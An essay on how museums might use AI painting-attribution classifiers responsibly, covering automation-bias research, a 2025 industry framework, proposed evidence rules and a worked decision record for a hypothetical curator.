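Museums might hope that a curator who has to answer for a decision will check a score more carefully. Psychologists first tested this idea in simulated cockpits. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes 80 students who carried out flight tasks, half of them with a computer aid that prompted them to act. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The aid gave six prompts that contradicted the gauges, and on average the students followed 3.92 of them, even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was really 94.

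Making people accountable sometimes helps. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues found less of this deference among people who saw themselves as accountable (*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, 1996). In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

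A more recent experiment used a task closer to a curator's, because participants had time to check the basis for a score. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, most of them students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, which participants could discover only by opening further pages. One group learned that the law made them responsible for checking the AI's assessment and that they would have to explain their choice.

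| Instructions | Detail pages opened, first task | Right choices out of 5, first task | Right choices out of 5, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the dashboard works | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| The same, with a warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| The same, with a reminder of their responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

People who received the reminder felt more responsible, but they did not clearly check more than the first group, and they did not choose better applicants. The warning led to more checking but no clear gain in accuracy, though the people who received it rated their own decisions more highly. With about 30 people in each group, Kupfer and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit. Their participants also had no real applicants and no expert audience, whereas Maar may have to defend an attribution to other specialists for years.

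What a curator is accountable for probably matters too. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulation study in which automation bias fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A curator whose director cares mainly about closing a purchase on time is accountable for meeting a deadline instead. If the museum judges her only on whether she turns out to be right, she may choose the answer that is easiest to excuse, and a mistake that agrees with an algorithm's score of 0.84 is easier to excuse than one that contradicts it. The museum can reduce this pressure by judging her on whether she looked at the available evidence and weighed it as she had planned.

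A second signature is a weak safeguard by itself. In another flight study that Kupfer and colleagues describe, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which always showing a second opinion beside an AI's recommendation, whether from another person or another AI model, reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. When participants could decide when to ask another person, over-reliance sometimes fell without under-reliance increasing. Maar should therefore be free to ask for a second opinion, but she should ask before she opens the score. Otherwise she may ask only when she dislikes the result.

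### A signature without control

A human signature can also make a process look supervised when the signer has little control over it. Suppose Maar has one afternoon, a report that gives a single score and no error rates, and a director who has already announced the purchase. If the attribution later fails, the company can point out that its score was only advisory, and the museum can point to her signature. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that a decision aid can also weaken its user's sense of responsibility.

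Giving people the final say over a tool's recommendation can make them more willing to use it without improving their decisions. In the experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, participants delegated a prediction to an algorithm instead of another person in 66 per cent of cases. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident, but it made the predictions less accurate.

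Maar could not expect to pass much of the blame to the algorithm. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that when somebody followed advice, observers assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. The differences were only two or three points, and the advice concerned selfish or generous choices, so this is limited evidence about mistaken attributions. It suggests that people will not readily accept reliance on a program as an excuse. Some of the Greek teachers, however, seem to have felt that an AI grader shared the responsibility for a mark.

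Whether Maar deserves blame depends on what she could have done. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between following a system without checking evidence that is easily available and following it despite knowing that the evidence contradicts it. It describes the first as plausibly negligent. By that standard, Maar is at fault if the studio's account book is in the museum library and she never opens it. If she reads about the payment to the assistant and still follows the score, she has trusted the classifier too much. But if the account book is in a private archive that refused her access, her signature should not make her responsible for what the book contains.

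The museum can hold each party responsible for what it controls. The company answers for its error rates and training list, the registrar for the photograph and the sealed score, and the director for the deadline. Maar answers for the label, so she needs the authority to reject the score or leave the question open, and enough time to study the panel.

### The 2025 framework

The most detailed guidance written for this market is the framework that Art Recognition and the Center for Art Law published in November 2025. In it, Popovici and colleagues ask developers to disclose how many works by the artist and by others they used for training, which experts helped choose them, and where the training set has gaps. The comparison set should ideally include workshop pictures, copies, forgeries and works that scholars no longer attribute to the artist. Developers should also keep a history of model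 versions and have qualified outsiders vet a system before anyone relies on it. Results should take the form of probabilities with an explanation, and even a high probability needs support from experts, provenance research or laboratory analysis.

These demanding requirements would rule out Art Recognition's accounts of the Oslo Van Gogh, which omit whether the portrait was among the training pictures. If companies complied, buyers could check much of what they now have to take on trust.

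The provisions on error rates are weaker. Popovici and colleagues call for "known error rates" when a disputed attribution goes to court, and otherwise suggest accuracy, precision and recall as measures. Precision is the share of works accepted as genuine that are genuine, so it depends on which pictures people submit. The framework does not call for separate results on works by pupils and copyists. Its glossary defines a confidence score as "a calibrated prediction", but the framework does not require developers to publish evidence of calibration.

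The scheduled review every two to three years applies to the guidelines themselves. Training sets should have "regular review", with no stated interval, and developers should retrain models when better methods appear. A company could therefore release several versions of a classifier between reviews of the guidelines, and it would not have to rescore pictures it had judged with an older version.

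Popovici and colleagues recommend reading AI findings alongside expert assessments, but their framework does not require curators to look at a painting before seeing its score. They warn against accepting or rejecting AI findings uncritically but offer no way to measure either. A museum could follow every recommendation while its curators adopted every score. They also propose a compliance officer to oversee legal and ethical conduct, but this person would not be answerable for any particular attribution.

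Art Recognition sells the kind of analysis that the framework regulates, and no independent body enforces the framework. This commercial interest does not make the advice bad, and outside vetting would take the company time and money. But a seller has more reason to regulate how it describes a score than to find out how often customers follow a wrong one, so museums themselves would need to require a record of those errors.

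### Lawsuits against experts

People who give opinions on authorship have faced lawsuits for about a century. Sula's *New Tools for Old Problems* describes a 1920s case in which an owner sued the dealer Joseph Duveen for telling a newspaper that her supposed Leonardo, a version of *La Belle Ferronnière*, was not authentic. American law protects pure opinion, but experts can be liable for opinions mixed with statements of fact, and Sula argues that attributions are mixed in this way. The Andy Warhol Foundation spent $7 million on one suit over its authentication decisions and then went to court with its insurer. Several other artists' foundations afterwards stopped authenticating works.

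Sula suggests that an AI result could protect experts by giving their conclusions factual support. It might, but the other side could ask why an expert relied on a classifier that accepts 30 per cent of studio pictures. A detailed record also gives the other side more to attack, but it gives the expert evidence that she investigated carefully and stated her doubts at the time. That evidence would be hard to reconstruct years later.

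Sula explains that American courts expect art buyers to investigate anything suspicious about a sale, and that a low score might count as a warning sign. A buyer who ordered a score and ignored a low result could then be in a worse legal position than one who never ordered it, which would give some buyers a reason to avoid testing.

### What a court would ask about a score

In American federal courts, an art historian who bases her expert testimony on a classifier must already satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Her testimony must help the court, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods that she has applied reliably to the case. The rule may not apply if a dealer with no technical knowledge simply reports that a program gave the painting a score of 86 per cent.

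Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same requirements to AI output that a party presents without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft these rules, gives a program that compares two works of art as an example of such evidence. The proposal has not become law. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* covers its history to June 2026.

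| Date | What happened to Rule 707 |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Department of Justice opposed |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | The public commented |
| May 2026 | The committee redrafted it and postponed a decision |
| June 2026 | The parent committee agreed to take no action yet |

In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The drafting committee met again in Boston on 15 October (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole effort to write AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027.

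Even if the rule never takes effect, the May redraft shows what a careful judge might ask. It would ordinarily require an expert who can explain how the system produced its result. In exceptional cases, a party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, courts should consider whether the training data suit the case, whether the developers tested the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have examined it, and whether someone else can reproduce the output. A classifier tested only against artists outside a master's workshop would do badly on these questions if the dispute were over whether the master or his assistants made the work.

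Sula quotes terms under which Art Recognition's clients may not name its software as evidence in legal proceedings or call its staff as witnesses. If those terms still apply, a client would struggle to find someone to explain the score. The terms are also hard to reconcile with the framework's demand for disclosure in legal disputes. Before buying an analysis, a museum should ask whether the company will defend it in court.

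Another proposal for closing the gap is to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin makes it in an article whose abstract Solum (2026) reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Witnesses generally may not testify about what another person told them, and Bellin would apply the same rule to a program's output, with exceptions for output that deserves admission. The committee thinks the present hearsay rule probably does not cover AI, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Both proposals would make it harder for the dealer to put a bare percentage before a jury.

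The EU AI Act probably does not impose oversight duties on ordinary attribution tools. Popovici and colleagues refer readers to Article 13, which covers the information that suppliers must provide, and Article 26, which covers the duties of organisations that use a system. Article 14 requires human oversight. All three apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The listed uses include hiring, education, policing and the administration of justice, but not deciding who painted a picture, so a museum that orders a score before a purchase would normally fall outside these duties. The duties could apply to a tool designed for police to evaluate evidence in a forgery investigation, or for judges to establish the facts of a case.

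### Who pays and who can hide the result

There is no general legal duty to disclose scores, so contracts largely determine who sees them. The owner usually pays for the analysis and can keep a low score private, which affects what a buyer should conclude even from an honestly reported high score.

When Maar raises her estimate for the master from 30 to 58 per cent after an acceptance, she assumes that the owner ordered only one analysis. Suppose he would have gone to a second company after a rejection, and its classifier has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes. The chance of at least one acceptance then rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent for a picture by the master and from 30 to 51 per cent for one by his studio, so an acceptance raises her estimate only to 46 per cent.

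A missing score can also be informative. If half of all owners order an analysis and hide every rejection, a panel without a score is more likely to have been rejected, and Maar's estimate should fall from 30 to 21 per cent. As testing becomes more common, she will have more reason to ask why an owner has not shown her a score.

Auction houses have treated AI reports differently. In 2024 the Zurich house Germann sold a watercolour attributed to Marianne von Werefkin with an analysis by Art Recognition as its authentication. Sotheby's has stood by its cataloguing of the Badminton House *Lute Player* despite a high score from Art Recognition. Sula expects sellers to use scores in marketing and auction houses to commission their own scores as a further check, although an auction house also earns more when a work is attributed to a more prestigious artist.

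A museum can remove some of these incentives by commissioning the analysis itself for a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result or the picture's value. The contract should let the museum publish the score, whatever it is. The seller should sign a statement listing every earlier analysis they know of, including unfavourable ones.

### A record for one painting

The museum's record for *Old Woman with a Candle* might look like this.

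| Entry | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Person who decides | Ines Maar, curator. The director can refuse the purchase but can't change the label |
| First judgement, 3 March | "Studio of". Master 30 per cent, studio 70. The hands are weaker than in any secure work by the master |
| Plan before opening the score, 16 March | An acceptance would raise the master to 58 per cent, and a rejection would lower him to 3 |
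| Model | Version 3.2, threshold 0.60. In tests it accepted 19 of 20 pictures by the master and 9 of 30 by his studio |
| Score, 17 March | 0.84. A second photograph scored 0.81. Without the areas that may be repainted, the panel scored 0.79 |
| Change of mind | Master 58 per cent, studio 42 |
| Reason | The score alone. Maar saw nothing new in the panel |
| Decision | Keep "studio of" and add that the master may have painted the panel |
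| Dissent | Joris Claes, conservator, thinks a restorer repainted the hands, so their weakness reveals nothing about the original painter. He would start at 50 per cent and end at 76 |
| Payment | The museum paid a fixed fee. The seller declares that he knows of no other analysis |
| Evidence that would reopen the case | An X-ray showing the original hands, or a record of payment to an assistant |
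| Use as training data | None while the attribution is uncertain |

Maar now thinks the master slightly more likely than his studio to have painted the panel, but decides that the estimate is too uncertain to justify changing the label on the score alone. The classifier was tested on only 30 studio pictures, so its true acceptance rate for them could be from 15 to 49 per cent, which puts the chance that the master painted the panel anywhere from 73 down to 45 per cent. Another curator might prefer "attributed to" and would find enough information in the record to argue for it.

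Without the entry for the change of mind, a later reader would see the same label before and after the score and conclude that Maar had ignored it. The company may return 0.55 for the same photograph two years later, and the recorded model version would let the museum establish that the program had changed, not the evidence.

Claes's dissent is useful because an X-ray can test it. If the X-ray shows strong original hands under the repainting, another curator reviews the case and adds a dated entry, leaving Maar's earlier ones in place. The museum can publish this history without the price or confidential details about the seller.

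### Keeping tests, skills and labels sound

A classifier's error rates apply only to the version that developers tested. The museum can keep a set of pictures whose makers are known from evidence other than style and run every new version on it. Testing the same pictures each time makes even a small set informative. Suppose a new version accepts six studio pictures that the old one rejected, and rejects none that the old one accepted. If the two versions were equally strict, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all six would go the same way only about one time in 32. The contract should forbid the company from training on photographs of these pictures, and the museum should regularly replace some of the pictures in case the company does so anyway.

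The museum should log every score, including the ones that Maar follows. A log of overrides alone would omit the cases where she was wrong to follow the classifier. At three scores a year, she would need a decade to collect 30 cases, and few would have a known answer. Museums could learn sooner by pooling their logs in a common format. Even without known answers, a log can show a habit, such as setting aside low scores only for pictures that the museum owns.

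Nobody appears to have measured whether connoisseurs lose skill when they use classifiers. The disputed fall in endoscopists' unaided detection rates is a reason to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a further, largely untested concern that generative models may encourage deference because their fluent language sounds more certain than the results justify. A curator may similarly defer to a score when a company adds a polished written explanation.

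Maar's sealed first judgements give her regular practice without the classifier. Each year the museum can include pictures of known authorship among those she judges, and track her unaided accuracy to find out whether her skill is changing. Trainees should attribute many pictures before they see any scores, since they have no earlier skill to fall back on if the classifier fails.

The slowest damage may come from attribution labels influenced by a classifier's scores. Suppose a master's catalogue lists 100 accepted works, and a classifier examines 50 disputed pictures that his studio actually painted. It wrongly accepts 15, and scholars add ten of those to the catalogue. The developers then train a new version on the enlarged catalogue, with ten studio pictures labelled as the master's. The old version also looks more accurate than it is. It accepts only five of the 40 pictures still labelled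 as studio work, so its apparent false-acceptance rate falls from 30 to 12.5 per cent.

In their framework, Popovici and colleagues suggest that scholars preparing a catalogue raisonné use AI findings as advisory material. They also tell developers to check their training labels against catalogues raisonnés and update them when attributions change. Each recommendation is reasonable alone, but following both could encourage a cycle in which a classifier's mistakes enter a catalogue and return as its own training examples.

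To prevent this, each catalogue entry should state whether the attribution would stand without the score, and developers should exclude from training any attribution that would not. For older entries, they can use the last edition of the catalogue published before scores became available and add only later changes based on documents or laboratory findings. This leaves out some good stylistic scholarship, so they should also train a second version on the current catalogue and examine the pictures for which the two versions give different results. The museum should keep *Old Woman with a Candle* out of both training sets until an X-ray, a payment record or other independent evidence settles who painted it.
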